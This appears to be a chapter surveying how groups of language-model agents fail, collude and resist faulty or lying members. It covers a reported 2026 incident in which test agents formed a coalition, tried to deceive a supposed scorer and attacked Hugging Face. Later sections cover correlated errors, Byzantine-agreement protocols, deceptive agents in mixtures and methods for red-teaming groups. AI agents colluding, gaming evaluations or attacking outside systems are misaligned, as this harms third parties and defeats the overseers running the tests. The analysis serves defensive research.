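The agents in these experiments compete. In July 2026, agents that had no reason to compete formed a very large coalition while OpenAI was testing them, and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reconstructs how they worked together from their messages and about 1,300 transcripts of their actions and reasoning.

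OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test in which each agent must use one specified software flaw to obtain a secret string called a flag. OpenAI intended to isolate the agents from each other. Many tasks were impossible by mistake, and agents given one of these often looked for ways to cheat. Some found traces of other agents in a shared software store and began leaving messages there. Between 8 and 13 July, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack, mainly hoping to find out how the test was scored.

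The agents coordinated explicitly. One agent asked for help with its impossible task, and within three hours 53 agents were posting. A later agent with a much larger computing budget took over the organising. METR estimates that it issued about a tenth of all assignments while it was active. Nine of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work that traced back to it.

The agents also developed rules for sharing resources. A file could have an owner, and others could post HOLD or VETO to stop an action. When the owner of one shared file stopped responding, a teammate looked up how long others had waited in a similar case, announced a countdown and took over the file when nobody objected. The owner later returned and thanked the teammate. The rules did not always work. Another agent gave its peers about 40 seconds to veto a risky plan and went ahead when nobody answered.

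After one agent accidentally posted under another's name, some agents started signing their messages. At least 19 published the keys needed to check their signatures, and together they sent 429 signed messages. They had rediscovered part of the classical defence against false identities, though at least one agent seems to have acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

METR noticed no free-riding, in which a self-interested agent uses the others' discoveries and contributes nothing. Some agents ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own tasks, because the results would help the rest. Recruiters looked for agents that had little budget left and sometimes pressured them. One agent with plenty of budget left decided that its own chances were probably gone and concluded, "Sacrifice rational." Guarantees such as k-resilience assume that coalition members want higher payoffs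 for themselves, so they would not cover agents like these.

The incident also involved a shared error. The agents had concluded from a paper describing ExploitGym that a scorer would check how they obtained their flags. Within hours they had worked out how to generate the correct flags, but they did not rely on these flags because they expected the check to disqualify them. As METR understands it, OpenAI used no such check, and the agents could have received full marks at once. Most of their joint work, including the attack, was an attempt to understand the supposed check or pass it by deception. Communication made the error worse because established members passed the belief on to newcomers.

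Not all similar behaviour came from communication. When the top level of the message board became crowded, one agent created a separate mailbox for its replies, but nobody used it. About five hours later another agent created one too, and METR believes it had the idea independently. Someone who saw only the two mailboxes in a log would have had reason to suspect imitation.

METR's account of why the agents acted as they did is less certain than its message counts, because it had to rely on AI agents it calls "often-unreliable" for much of the transcript reading. These readers ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the incident, and often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript they were reading. METR could not rule out that they had deliberately misled it.

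### Do copies count as one agent or many?

About 95 per cent of the agents involved in the attack were copies of one unreleased OpenAI model, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol. Although most were copies of the same model, they acted in several ways like separate agents. They worked in parallel with different tasks, budgets and information, and they disagreed with each other. One recognised the attack as malicious and stayed out of it, and others complained that their peers had overwritten their work.

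An argument that persuades one copy will probably persuade others in a similar position, so treating the copies as independent would be just as wrong. Of 533 agents that had been using the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90 per cent soon joined it.

How a designer should count copies therefore depends on what is being estimated. An estimate of how much harm a coalition could do should count every copy, because each can do work. For an estimate of how likely most of the group is to fail, the designer should assume that the copies fail together unless tests show otherwise. Common ownership, which set the size of a coalition in the earlier examples, is also an incomplete guide, because OpenAI ran all these agents but the coalition was not following its orders.

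### What shared errors do to a vote

Majority voting shows how much independence is worth. Suppose seven voters answer a yes-or-no question and each is wrong 20 per cent of the time. If their errors are independent, the probability that at least four are wrong is

35(0.2⁴)(0.8³) + 21(0.2⁵)(0.8²) + 7(0.2⁶)(0.8) + 0.2⁷ ≈ 0.033.

The majority is therefore wrong in 3.3 per cent of cases.

Now suppose that 10 per cent of questions fool all seven voters, and that on the others each voter errs independently at a rate of 1/9. Each is still wrong 20 per cent of the time, since 0.1 + 0.9 × 1/9 = 0.2. The majority is wrong whenever the common cause strikes, and in about 0.4 per cent of the remaining cases:

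0.1 + 0.9 × 0.004 ≈ 0.104.

The vote's error rate has tripled to 10.4 per cent, although testing any single voter would show no difference. Adding voters doesn't help much. With 21 voters, the majority is wrong about 0.1 per cent of the time if errors are independent, but 10 per cent of the time with the common cause.

He and Yu (2026), in *Semantic Quorum Assurance*, measure this dependence by the correlation between two agents' failures. If both fail at rate p, it is

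ρ = (P(both fail) − p²) / (p(1 − p)).

In the example, both voters fail together with probability 0.111, so ρ is about 0.44. A standard statistical formula, n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ), converts ρ into an equivalent number of independent voters. An average of the seven votes is only about as reliable as an average of 1.9 independent ones.

### How often language models make the same mistake

When a question has more than two possible answers, wrong votes can split, so a wrong majority is likely only if voters tend to choose the same wrong answer. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often pairs of models chose the same wrong answer on multiple-choice questions that both got wrong.

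| Collection | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected from random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| HuggingFace leaderboard | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

Random choice is a weak baseline for shared errors, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others to both people and models. An error in the answer key would also make two models that were both right seem to share a mistake. But Kim and colleagues cite work by Wenger and Kenett in which language models' answers to creative tasks resembled each other much more than people's answers did.

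Models shared more errors if they came from the same developer or used the same basic architecture. On the HuggingFace questions, a common developer raised agreement by about 7 percentage points and a common architecture by about 8. More accurate models also shared more errors, even after Kim and colleagues controlled for developer and architecture. A Google model and a model from another company, Writer, chose the same wrong answer 99.87 per cent of the time, although no public information links the two.

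These shared errors also affect monitoring. Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to grade other models and found that it overrated those less accurate than itself, because it marked their shared mistakes as correct. The effect was especially strong for models from its own developer. A language model that checks a group of agents can therefore approve the mistakes the group is most likely to make.

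### Does using different models help?

Using different models improves a vote to the extent that they fail on different questions. Each voter in the table below is wrong 20 per cent of the time.

| Seven voters | Wrong majority |
|---|---|
| Errors fully independent | 3.3% |
| Seven different models, but 5% of questions fool all of them | 6.4% |
| Three models with 3, 2 and 2 copies; each model has its own 10% of questions that fool all its copies | 7.7% |
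| Seven copies of one model; 10% of questions fool all of them | 10.4% |

Although the three models fail independently, they gain less than one might expect, because when the model with three copies fails, one more mistake is enough for a wrong majority. Spreading the votes over more models would help, provided those models also fail independently.

A designer may have to accept weaker models to get this independence, since the most accurate ones tend to share errors. Seven independent voters that are each wrong 25 per cent of the time produce a wrong majority in 7.1 per cent of cases, which is still better than the seven more accurate but correlated copies. If each voter is wrong 30 per cent of the time, the majority is wrong in 12.6 per cent of cases, and the copies are the better choice.

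Kim and colleagues conclude that using several models is "not a panacea". In one of their simulations, up to 20 firms each used a randomly chosen language model to rank the same applicants and interviewed the top quarter. With 20 firms, about 20 per cent of applicants got no interview, compared with about 0.3 per cent if the rankings had been random and independent. Some of that gap is reasonable, because good judges should agree that certain applicants do not fit the job, but it also shows that firms choosing their models separately can still end up with similar rankings.

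He and Yu's system for reviewing changes to cloud infrastructure requires reviewers from different model families with different roles. Without better evidence, it treats failures by reviewers from the same family as highly correlated, up to ρ = 1. In He and Yu's own tests, a single reviewer approved 18.5 per cent of unsafe changes and the panel 0.3 per cent. Diversity probably does not explain the whole improvement, because the panel also used weighted votes and vetoes. Even seven fully independent reviewers, each with the single reviewer's error rate, would approve about 2.5 per cent of unsafe changes by simple majority.

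Developers can check whether their models err independently by giving them questions with known answers and measuring ρ, the correlation between their errors. They need to repeat this for each kind of task, because two models that make independent errors in arithmetic may make the same errors when judging a security risk. They should also check the evidence the models receive, because unrelated models that rely on the same faulty thermometer are misled as easily as copies of one model.

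Diversity is a weaker remedy for collusion because it does not remove the agents' reasons to cooperate. In the Hugging Face incident, copies of two different models worked on the same message board. Using different models was evidently not enough to prevent cooperation. However, both models came from one developer, so the case provides little evidence about models trained by different companies.

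## Language-model agents under Byzantine faults

Groups of language-model agents can fail to agree even when a few lines of ordinary code would succeed. In a number game devised by Berdoz and colleagues, each honest agent starts with a random number between 0 and 50. Each round, every agent sends the group a number and a short justification, then votes on whether to stop. The game ends when two-thirds of all agents vote to stop, or after 50 rounds. Agreement is valid only if all honest agents hold the same number and the result meets correct-proposal validity, meaning that at least one honest agent started with that number.

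Without adversaries, a conventional program could win this game in one round by having every agent adopt the lowest number sent. The language-model agents reached valid agreement in only 41.6 per cent of runs without adversaries. Agents using the 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 succeeded in 67.4 per cent of these runs, compared with 15.8 per cent for those using the 8-billion-parameter version. Success fell from 46.6 per cent in groups of four to 33.3 per cent in groups of sixteen.

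Warning the agents that Byzantine agents might be present made agreement harder, even when there were none. The larger model succeeded in 75.4 per cent of runs when its instructions did not mention Byzantine agents. With the warning, success fell to 59.1 per cent and agreement took about twice as long.

### How traitors stall a vote

Berdoz and colleagues then added between one and four Byzantine agents to eight honest ones and ran each setting 25 times. These adversaries were weaker than the classical kind, because they had to send everyone the same message and could not forge or block anyone else's. The honest agents could therefore still have agreed in one round by all adopting the lowest number, though a Byzantine agent might have supplied it. The language-model agents agreed less often than they had without Byzantine agents, mostly because they ran out of time. They rarely settled on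 an invalid number.

The stopping rule, which requires two-thirds of the agents to vote to stop, probably explains part of this. With eight honest agents and four Byzantine ones, that means eight votes. If the Byzantine agents vote to continue, which their instructions described as usually best, the game stops only when every honest agent votes to stop in the same round. The same is true with three Byzantine agents, since two-thirds of eleven rounds up to eight. With only one, six votes are enough, so the game can stop even if two honest agents vote to continue.

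Invalid results were also scarce partly because the adversaries were told to prevent agreement, which gave them no reason to steer the group towards a number of their own. An adversary with a stake in the result might cause more wrong decisions and fewer stalls. The samples are also small. If half of 25 runs succeed, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 32 to 68 per cent.

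### Voting by confidence

All numbers in this game are equally good, but most questions have better and worse answers, and an agent may have some idea of how good its own answer is. The CP-WBFT protocol, described in *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2025), therefore weights agents by their confidence.

The protocol can measure confidence in two ways. In the simpler one, each agent writes a number from 0 to 1 after its answer. In the other, a small classifier takes the values inside the agent's neural network while it produces the answer and turns them into a probability that the answer is right. The classifier is trained on answers known to be right or wrong. On test questions in school mathematics, it judged about 85 per cent of answers correctly.

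The group then decides in two steps:

1. Each agent compares its confidence with that of its neighbours, and adopts the answer of a neighbour that is more confident.
2. The group chooses the answer whose supporters have the highest average confidence. The number of supporters matters only if there is a tie.

Under the second step, one agent with a confidence of 0.95 overrides six that share a different answer at 0.9. Zheng and colleagues report that the protocol works even when six of seven agents are malicious. When every agent could communicate with every other and the protocol read their internal values, average accuracy rose from 14 to 100 per cent on both school mathematics and XSTest, a set of questions that tests whether models can tell harmless requests from dangerous ones.

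The "malicious" agents in these experiments were weaker models that received the same instructions as the honest agent. The weaker model was GPT-3.5-turbo alongside GPT-4o-mini, or Llama 3 alongside Llama 3.1. These agents made mistakes without trying to deceive anyone, and their confidence estimates were honest.

Zheng and colleagues also used only ten questions per task, chosen because the stronger model tended to get them right and the weaker one wrong. The starting accuracy of 14 per cent is one in seven, which is what we would see if the honest agent got all ten questions right and the other six agents got them all wrong. This selection leaves out the cases most likely to defeat the method, in which the stronger model is confidently wrong. In the mathematics test with written confidence, the agents averaged 70 per cent before exchanging anything. Even if the honest agent was always right,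 the six "malicious" agents must have been right 65 per cent of the time.

Written confidence worked much worse on XSTest. The group responded correctly to only 20 to 40 per cent of the questions, depending on the network. The internal probe did better, but it needs genuine readings from every agent, and someone who runs a Byzantine agent on their own machine could send false readings.

### Why the classical bound still holds

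The experiments by Zheng and colleagues address a different problem from the theorem that sets the classical limit of n ≥ 3f + 1. They therefore do not contradict the theorem, although Zheng and colleagues describe their results as exceeding the limit.

In the classical proof, a lieutenant who hears "attack" from the commander and "retreat" from a colleague cannot tell which order is genuine. By contrast, an agent that can reliably solve a school mathematics problem does not need the other agents' votes, and six wrong answers from them will not change its answer. This is a case of external validity, in which agents can test a proposed decision for themselves.

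These experiments also don't test agreement, because each group has only one honest agent and so no two honest agents could disagree. Under the classical theorem, some pattern of lies defeats any protocol in too small a group, so a protocol can succeed against ten sets of honest mistakes without contradicting the theorem. To challenge it, Zheng and colleagues would need several honest agents to agree on something they cannot check, such as one member's private observation, while the Byzantine agents send conflicting messages to different agents.

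### One agent that claims to be certain

*Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2026) tested CP-WBFT against an agent that lies about its confidence. The test group had four agents running on GPT-5, two on the weaker GPT-4o, and one adversary. The adversary sent an answer to an unrelated question and always claimed a confidence of 1.0.

When every agent was connected to every other, average accuracy on 30 commonsense questions fell from 69.0 to 14.3 per cent. These averages include the adversary, which scored zero, so the six honest agents averaged 16.7 per cent at the end, or five questions out of 30. Accuracy collapsed because the protocol's rule gave every agent that was less than certain a reason to adopt the liar's answer. In a network with fewer links, average accuracy fell only to 37.1 per cent.

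Lee and colleagues' own protocol, Self-Anchored Consensus, ignores what senders claim about their answers. Each agent first answers the question and scores its own answer from 0 to 1. The agents then repeat four steps for a fixed number of rounds:

1. Each agent sends its current answer to its neighbours.
2. Each agent scores every answer it receives. Its instructions are to solve the problem independently, compare the results and give a number from 0 to 1.
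3. From the neighbours that scored lower than its own answer, the agent drops the F with the lowest scores, or all of them if there are fewer than F.
4. The agent sees its own answer again, together with the remaining answers and their scores, and writes a new answer. It may keep the old one.

Suppose an agent scores its own answer 0.8 and its six neighbours' answers 0.95, 0.85, 0.7, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. With F = 3, it drops the three lowest-scoring answers and keeps the other three, including the one that scored 0.7. If it had scored its own answer 0.2, it would have dropped only the answer that scored 0.1. Each agent makes one call to a language model at the start and two per round, so seven agents need 91 calls to answer one question in six rounds.

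The third step adapts the method of Dolev and colleagues, which discards both the highest and the lowest numbers. Self-Anchored Consensus discards only low scores, so it always keeps a false answer that earns the highest score.

### What the network must guarantee

An agent that drops F messages in every round may cut itself off from the others. To prevent this, Lee and colleagues require the network to be (F + 1)-robust, which means that for any two separate groups of agents, at least one group contains an agent with F + 1 or more neighbours outside that group. They also require that no reliable agent has more than F Byzantine neighbours. They count honest agents that give wrong answers as Byzantine, so F has to allow for these as well as for agents that lie.

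Two triangles of agents joined by a single link form a network that is not 2-robust, because no agent has more than one neighbour outside its own triangle. With F = 1, the agents at the two ends of the link may each drop the other's message, and the triangles may then settle on different answers. If all n agents are connected to each other, the network is r-robust for r up to n/2, rounded up. Seven fully connected agents therefore meet the condition for F = 3, whereas classical agreement would allow only two Byzantine members.

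Lee and colleagues use this condition to make two claims. The first is that every answer an agent keeps scores at least as high as the lowest score it gives any reliable agent's answer. This is true for a reliable agent, but it can fail for an honest agent that is wrong and unsure of its answer. Suppose such an agent scores its own answer 0.1, a liar's answer 0.2 and all the reliable agents' answers 0.9. No neighbour's answer scored below 0.1, so the agent keeps them all, including the liar's. This may do little harm, because the agent also sees the answers that scored 0.9 and is instructed to prefer them.

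The second claim is that the filtering never breaks up the network. The proof shows that at least one agent can still reach all the others, directly or through intermediaries, but that agent may be Byzantine. Lee and colleagues conclude that the reliable agents stay connected to each other, which does not follow. With seven fully connected agents and F = 3, a reliable agent may have three reliable neighbours and three Byzantine ones. If the Byzantine agents write convincingly enough, the reliable agent may score its three reliable neighbours lowest and drop them all. If every reliable agent did the same, no reliable agent would hear from another.

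Both claims are only about scores, so they don't guarantee that a high-scoring answer is right. Whether it is right depends on how well the agents can judge answers.

### How well receiver-side scoring worked

In the test where CP-WBFT collapsed, Self-Anchored Consensus had an average accuracy of 69.5 per cent both before and after the exchange. The table gives results for fully connected groups of seven with F = 3. The figures are averages over all seven agents, counting the adversaries' answers as wrong.

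| Questions | Honest agents | Adversaries | CP-WBFT | Self-Anchored Consensus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 commonsense questions | 4 GPT-5, 2 GPT-4o | 1 | 69.0% → 14.3% | 69.5% → 69.5% |
| 100 mathematics problems | 4 GPT-4o-mini, 2 GPT-3.5-turbo | 1 | 52.7% → 42.3% | 53.7% → 54.1% |
| AIME 2025, a mathematics competition | 4 stronger and 2 weaker Qwen3 models | 1 | 61.9% → 0% | 61.4% → 58.6% |
| HMMT-25, a mathematics competition | 4 GPT-5.6 Sol | 3 | 57.1% → 5.7% | 57.1% → 53.3% |

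The last row shows results for a much stronger model facing more adversaries. All four GPT-5.6 Sol agents solved every problem before they communicated, so the average across all seven agents was four in seven, or 57.1 per cent. After they communicated, the four agents' own accuracy fell from 100 to 10 per cent under CP-WBFT and to 93 per cent under Self-Anchored Consensus. Self-Anchored Consensus limited the damage, but the four agents would still have done better without exchanging answers.

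Communication helped weaker agents more. On 500 mathematics problems, with small Qwen models in a fully connected group, accuracy rose from 68 to 72 per cent for the stronger agents and from 42 to 55 per cent for the weaker ones. A majority of the honest agents was right 74.6 per cent of the time. Some of that gain might come from voting alone, and the main comparisons are with CP-WBFT rather than with a plain majority vote on the first answers.

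Lee and colleagues acknowledge that the protocol depends on the agents' judgement. An overconfident agent with a wrong answer may give correct answers low scores, drop them and never recover. The experiments covered only groups of seven and nine agents, questions that take a single exchange to answer, and one kind of adversary.

That adversary was much better at exposing CP-WBFT's weakness than their own protocol's. A receiver can easily reject an answer to an unrelated question, whatever confidence the sender claims. A more dangerous adversary would write a plausible solution with one hidden mistake, or address the scorer and ask for full marks. Each agent also scores all its neighbours' answers in one call to the model, so a liar's text could affect the scores of honest answers.

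### Evaluators that score the same answers

Self-Anchored Consensus leaves each agent with its own answer. DecentLLMs, the protocol in *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents* (Jo and Park, 2025), instead gives the user a single answer. It replaces protocols in which a leader proposes an answer and the other agents vote on it. In those protocols, consecutive Byzantine leaders can each waste a round, and the group may accept a leader's mediocre answer when another agent has a better one.

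In DecentLLMs, worker agents answer the same question in parallel. Evaluator agents then score each answer from 0 to 20 on five criteria, such as whether it invents facts or contradicts itself. The evaluators share their scores through a broadcast procedure that prevents an evaluator from sending different scores to different recipients. Each evaluator then computes the geometric median of the scores for each answer, and the answer with the highest result is selected. The protocol assumes that most workers and most evaluators are honest and that messages arrive within a known time.

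DecentLLMs answered 71 of 100 difficult multiple-choice questions correctly. Jo and Park give 64 for leader-based voting with a two-thirds threshold and 50 with a simple majority. Both figures are pessimistic because Jo and Park assumed, instead of running the votes, that the leader always proposes a middling answer just good enough to pass. They measured DecentLLMs' decision time at about 221 seconds, however many agents were Byzantine. The leader-based protocols took longer with each additional Byzantine agent, under the assumption that every Byzantine agent leads before any honest one does.

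In a worked example of the protocol, eight honest evaluators score ten answers, while a growing number of Byzantine evaluators give full marks to a Byzantine worker's answer and zero to all the others. The correct answer still wins with six Byzantine evaluators, but the false answer wins with seven, even though eight of the fifteen evaluators are honest. Jo and Park do not prove that the best answer wins whenever most evaluators are honest, and this example shows that it can lose.

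The geometric median is vulnerable here because seven identical lies pull it in the same direction, while the honest evaluators' scores differ, so their pulls partly cancel. A plain median of the total scores would have kept the winning answer ahead of the false one. Every honest evaluator gave the winning answer at least 66 out of 100 and the false answer at most 39. Because eight of the fifteen evaluators were honest, the liars could not have pushed either median past those values.

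The evaluators were unreliable even when only one of the nine was Byzantine. In that case, a wrong answer scored 83.0, higher than two correct ones at 80.4 and 55.6. The false answers should also have been easy to spot, because Jo and Park created them by inserting advertisements and changing numbers at random.

### Where the faulty agent sits

Many teams of language-model agents have neither votes nor scores and simply pass work from one agent to another. Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, compared six such systems on four kinds of task. They sorted the teams into three structures:

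| Structure | How the agents work together | Loss of performance with faulty agents |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | Each agent passes its work to the next | 23.7% |
| Flat | The agents exchange work as equals | 10.5% |
| Hierarchical | One agent stands above others that also talk to each other | 5.5% |

Huang and colleagues attribute the hierarchy's advantage to the agent at the top, which sees several versions of the same work and can notice when one is wrong. This advantage depends on the top agent being reliable, since a faulty one would have the same power over the result as a dishonest coordinator in shared model training.

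One study made agents faulty either by rewriting their role descriptions to make them commit hidden mistakes, or by inserting mistakes directly into their messages. With GPT-3.5, inserting mistakes did slightly more damage (a loss of 12.1 per cent, compared with 11.4 per cent for rewritten roles). The agents with rewritten roles sometimes failed to produce an error, or lost track of their task and obeyed teammates who asked for corrections. An experiment that only instructs a model to be malicious may therefore use a weaker adversary than intended.

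Huang and colleagues also tried letting every agent challenge the others' output and adding an inspector that reviews and corrects messages. These two remedies recovered up to 96.4 per cent of the errors, but the inspector is another agent that the team has to trust.

Wolf, Yoon and Bogunovic (2025), in *This Is Your Doge, If It Please You*, studied an agent's position more closely in a mixture of agents, a layered system in which each layer reads the previous layer's answers and improves on them. Their system had two layers of three agents, followed by an aggregator that wrote the final answer. On AlpacaEval 2.0, where a judge model compares answers with those of an older GPT-4 model, the system won 49.2 per cent of comparisons. When one agent in the second layer argued for wrong conclusions, this fell to 37.9 per cent. The aggregator's model wins 38.1 per cent by itself, so one deceptive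 agent eliminated the benefit of adding the other agents.

The damage was greater in a multiple-choice reading test. The aggregator could not see the passage, and each of the other agents saw only part of it. With truthful agents, which knew the correct answer and argued for it, accuracy was 92.8 per cent. One deceptive agent in the second layer cut it to 44.3 per cent, close to the 37.9 per cent that the aggregator's model scored by guessing without the passage.

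This was the worst case that Wolf and colleagues found. In another version, with a different aggregator, every agent except the aggregator could read the whole passage. One deceptive agent then lowered accuracy from 97.4 to 87.8 per cent. Splitting up the information makes a group more vulnerable because the others cannot check what a liar says about its own part. Removing the deceptive agent's contribution raised accuracy by 15 to 45 percentage points, even though the group lost that agent's part of the passage.

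Deceptive agents closer to the final decision sometimes did less damage. Accuracy fell to 23.2 per cent with three deceptive agents in the first layer, but was 64.2 per cent with three in the second. Deceptive agents in the second layer read truthful answers from the first, which made their own arguments less misleading. When Wolf and colleagues withheld those answers from them, deceptive agents did more damage in the second layer than in the first.

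The best defence in the reading test converts the second layer's answers into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, sorts them into two clusters and discards the smaller one. It raised accuracy from 44 to 82 per cent against one deceptive agent, and on AlpacaEval it restored the full benefit of the mixture. But the second layer has only three members, so if two told the same lie, the defence would discard the honest answer. It could also discard an honest answer from the only agent that had read the decisive part of the passage.

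### Promises that agents do not keep

All these defences examine what agents say, but an agent can send an acceptable message and then act against it. In *Byzantine Cheap Talk*, El Mir, Takáč and Lahlou (2026) tested this with a game called the stag hunt. Each of four players broadcasts one word, then hunts either a stag or a hare. If all four hunt the stag, each earns 10. Otherwise, those who hunt hares earn 3 and those who hunt the stag earn nothing.

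Without an adversary, all four players hunted the stag in 77 per cent of rounds. El Mir and colleagues then replaced one player with a script that always broadcast "stag" and always hunted a hare. Full cooperation fell to zero, but this follows from the rules, because one defector spoils the hunt. In the terms used earlier, everyone hunting the stag is not 1-immune.

The other three players hunted the stag 98 per cent of the time in the first round. After the first betrayal, this fell to 43 per cent in the second round, and it was still 38 per cent in the fifth. Their written reasoning showed that they had noticed the broken promise, and hunting a hare would have earned them 3 instead of nothing. After four failed rounds, one agent running on Qwen wrote that the repeated cooperative words might be a sign of growing trust.

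After the first betrayal, agents running on Mixtral and DeepSeek usually stopped hunting the stag for good, while those running on Qwen and Llama usually kept hunting it at least some of the time. Agents that stopped earned an average of 2.42 per round, and those that continued earned 0.45. When the script broke its promise only half the time, the other players hunted the stag in 61 per cent of their choices, and all four did so in 12 per cent of rounds.

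The liar's position mattered here too. El Mir and colleagues arranged the players in a star, so that those at the edge heard only from the central player. The honest players hunted the stag 28 per cent of the time when the central player was honest and 13 per cent when the central player was the liar.

In groups without an adversary, El Mir and colleagues also let each player see only two neighbours' words. Full cooperation occurred in 5 per cent of rounds when players knew about this restriction and in every round when they did not. The researchers suggest that players who know some words are hidden begin to worry about what the unseen players intend, much as a warning about traitors made the number game harder.

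The two sets of instructions differed in other ways, however. Players who knew about the restriction were also told to consider whether it was safe to cooperate, and those who did not know were never told how many players there were. Even when everyone could see every word, all players cooperated in 70 per cent of rounds with the first set of instructions and in every round with the second. Hidden messages cannot explain that gap, so at least part of the effect comes from the wording.

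## How to test a group beyond ordinary failures

Researchers have mostly tested language-model agents against adversaries that followed a script or a short instruction written in advance. A group that withstands such an adversary may still lose to one that studies the group first, so what a test can establish depends largely on how hard the tester looked for a better attack.

### From a threat model to a test

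A threat model describes the opponent a group has to withstand. *TAMAS* (Kavathekar, Jain and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of attacks on teams of four language-model agents, assumes an attacker that knows each agent's role and tools but not the model's inner workings. The attacker can insert text into requests or tool results, rewrite some agents' instructions and supply malicious tools. An experimenter can turn a description like this into settings for an experiment by answering five questions.

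| Question | What the tester has to set |
|---|---|
| Who may deviate? | The largest number of deviating agents, and the roles they may hold |
| What do they know? | Whether they see the honest agents' reports, the defence and the results of earlier runs |
| Can they communicate? | Whether they have a private channel, and whether it opens before the run |
| What do they want? | The payoff they try to raise, such as their own reward, an outsider's bribe or the group's failure |
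| Do they keep learning? | Whether they retrain between runs, and whether the honest agents do |

A test that specifies only how many agents may deviate leaves open which ones, and that can change the result. In *Colosseum*, Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2026) tested coalitions in a simulated hospital where one agent, the provisioner, controlled shared resources. They measured the group's shortfall from the best possible result on a scale from 0 to 1. When coalitions were told to sabotage the hospital to their own detriment, those that included the provisioner raised the shortfall to between 0.16 and 0.3. With one model, coalitions without the provisioner reached only 0.07, which is within the normal range. A tester who had corrupted only ordinary departments might have called that group robust.

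### A sequence of tests

| Test | What the deviating agents do | What a pass shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crashes and omissions | Stop, or lose messages, at random and at the worst moments | The group can manage without some reports | Any false report |
| Random errors | Make independent mistakes | The group tolerates noise | Errors that all point the same way |
| Fixed lies | Send prewritten false reports, including conflicting ones | The group withstands those lies | Lies fitted to the defence |
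| Adaptive attacks | Learn how to do the most harm | The search found nothing worse than the measured harm | Attacks the search missed |
| Self-interested deviation | One agent learns to raise its own payoff | The search found no profitable deviation by one agent | Joint deviations and unexpected goals |
| Coalitions | Several agents learn to raise their joint payoff | The same, for the coalitions tested | Larger coalitions and outside bribes |
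| False identities | One owner tries to join under several names | The admission procedure stopped those attempts | Stolen or rented identities |

The later tests take more effort, so it makes sense to fix the problems that the earlier ones expose first. Passing a later test doesn't make an earlier one unnecessary. A proof about Byzantine agents also covers crashes, but a test with a trained attacker may not, because the attacker tries only some of the possible behaviours and may never stop at the worst moment.

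Test results can change a great deal when opponents adapt to the agent instead of staying fixed. In *Approximate Exploitability*, Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020) trained an agent to play a small form of poker. It lost 0.72 points per game against a strong opponent that had not prepared for it, and about 2.2, averaged over the two seats, against an opponent trained specifically to exploit it.

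### Deviation gain and damage

Formal k-resilience and t-immunity are yes-or-no properties, and a tester also needs to know how badly a group falls short of them. Two measurements show this. Both use the same notation as the definitions of those properties, with σ now standing for the protocol. The deviation gain is the most that a coalition of up to k agents can earn by departing from the protocol:

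G(k) = max over K and τ_K of Σ_{i in K} [uᵢ(σ_{−K}, τ_K) − uᵢ(σ)].

The formula adds up the members' gains because members may be able to pay each other. G(k) is never negative, since a coalition can always follow the protocol.

Damage is the most that up to t arbitrary agents can cost the rest:

D(t) = max over T and τ_T of Σ_{i not in T} [uᵢ(σ) − uᵢ(σ_{−T}, τ_T)].

We can calculate exactly what happens with the seven robots that prefer speeds of 9, 10, 10, 11, 11, 12 and 14. Suppose they travel at the median of their reported speeds, and each robot loses 1 for every unit between that speed and the one it prefers. The 63 coalitions to check are 7 single robots, 21 pairs and 35 groups of three.

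No single robot or pair can raise its total payoff, so G(1) and G(2) are 0. G(3) is 1 because two of the three slowest robots can pay a faster one to bring the median down to 10, in a bribe like the one described earlier. Only 12 of the 63 coalitions can do this. A tester who picked five at random would miss all 12 about a third of the time.

D(1) is 0 even though a single Byzantine robot can harm some of the honest ones. If the robot that prefers 14 turns Byzantine and reports 0, the speed falls from 11 to 10. Three of the other robots gain 1 each and three lose 1 each, so the total doesn't change. The tester should therefore report the largest loss of any single honest agent alongside the total.

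### Training the deviators

No one can enumerate every plan once agents exchange free text, but a tester can search for effective ones. The usual method, which Li and colleagues used to test their belief-based teams, is to freeze the honest agents' policies and train deviators against them. Ordinary reinforcement learning is enough because the deviators face a fixed environment. The tester rewards every member of the coalition with the coalition's total payoff to estimate deviation gain, or with the honest agents' loss to estimate damage.

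The best plan that training finds gives a lower bound on the maximum deviation gain. If that plan earns 3, the maximum gain is at least 3. If training finds no profitable plan, the lower bound is 0, which was already certain. There may be no such plan, or the search may have been poor.

To measure how much a search can miss, Timbers and colleagues ran searches against simple poker strategies whose exact weaknesses they knew. Their learned search found 99 per cent of the possible winnings against a player that acted at random, but only 69 per cent against one that always called. An older search based on poker rules of thumb found 65 per cent against the random player and 99 per cent against the caller. A tester should therefore run several kinds of search and keep the highest result.

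*No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (2021) compares two ways to train an opponent against a frozen agent in the board game Diplomacy. The first treats the agent as a black box and applies standard reinforcement learning. The second starts from the agent's own networks and continues training them towards a best response to it. An attacker with a copy of the honest model could use the second method.

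*Human-Level Performance in No-Press Diplomacy via Equilibrium Search* (2020) also provides a precedent for a group of seven, in which a deviator was trained against six frozen players. An equal share of the score would be 14.3 per cent, and the deviator got at least 42 per cent, a deviation gain of roughly 28 percentage points or more. However, the frozen players were imitations of the real agent, which according to the paper is almost certainly harder to exploit. Training against imitations saves time, but the tester then has to try the resulting attack on the real group.

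*Beyond Reasoning* (2025) applies the method to a program that plays Liar's Poker, a bluffing game. Trained opponents won about 1 point per round against an early version and found later versions harder to exploit. The paper again treats the result as a lower bound on how exploitable the program is.

Some experimenters question the agents instead. *Coalition Formation in LLM Agent Networks* (2026) checks whether a set of coalitions is stable by asking each agent whether it would rather join another. This takes much less computation than training, but it can't reveal a plan the agent hasn't thought of or prefers to hide. It also covers only moves by one agent at a time.

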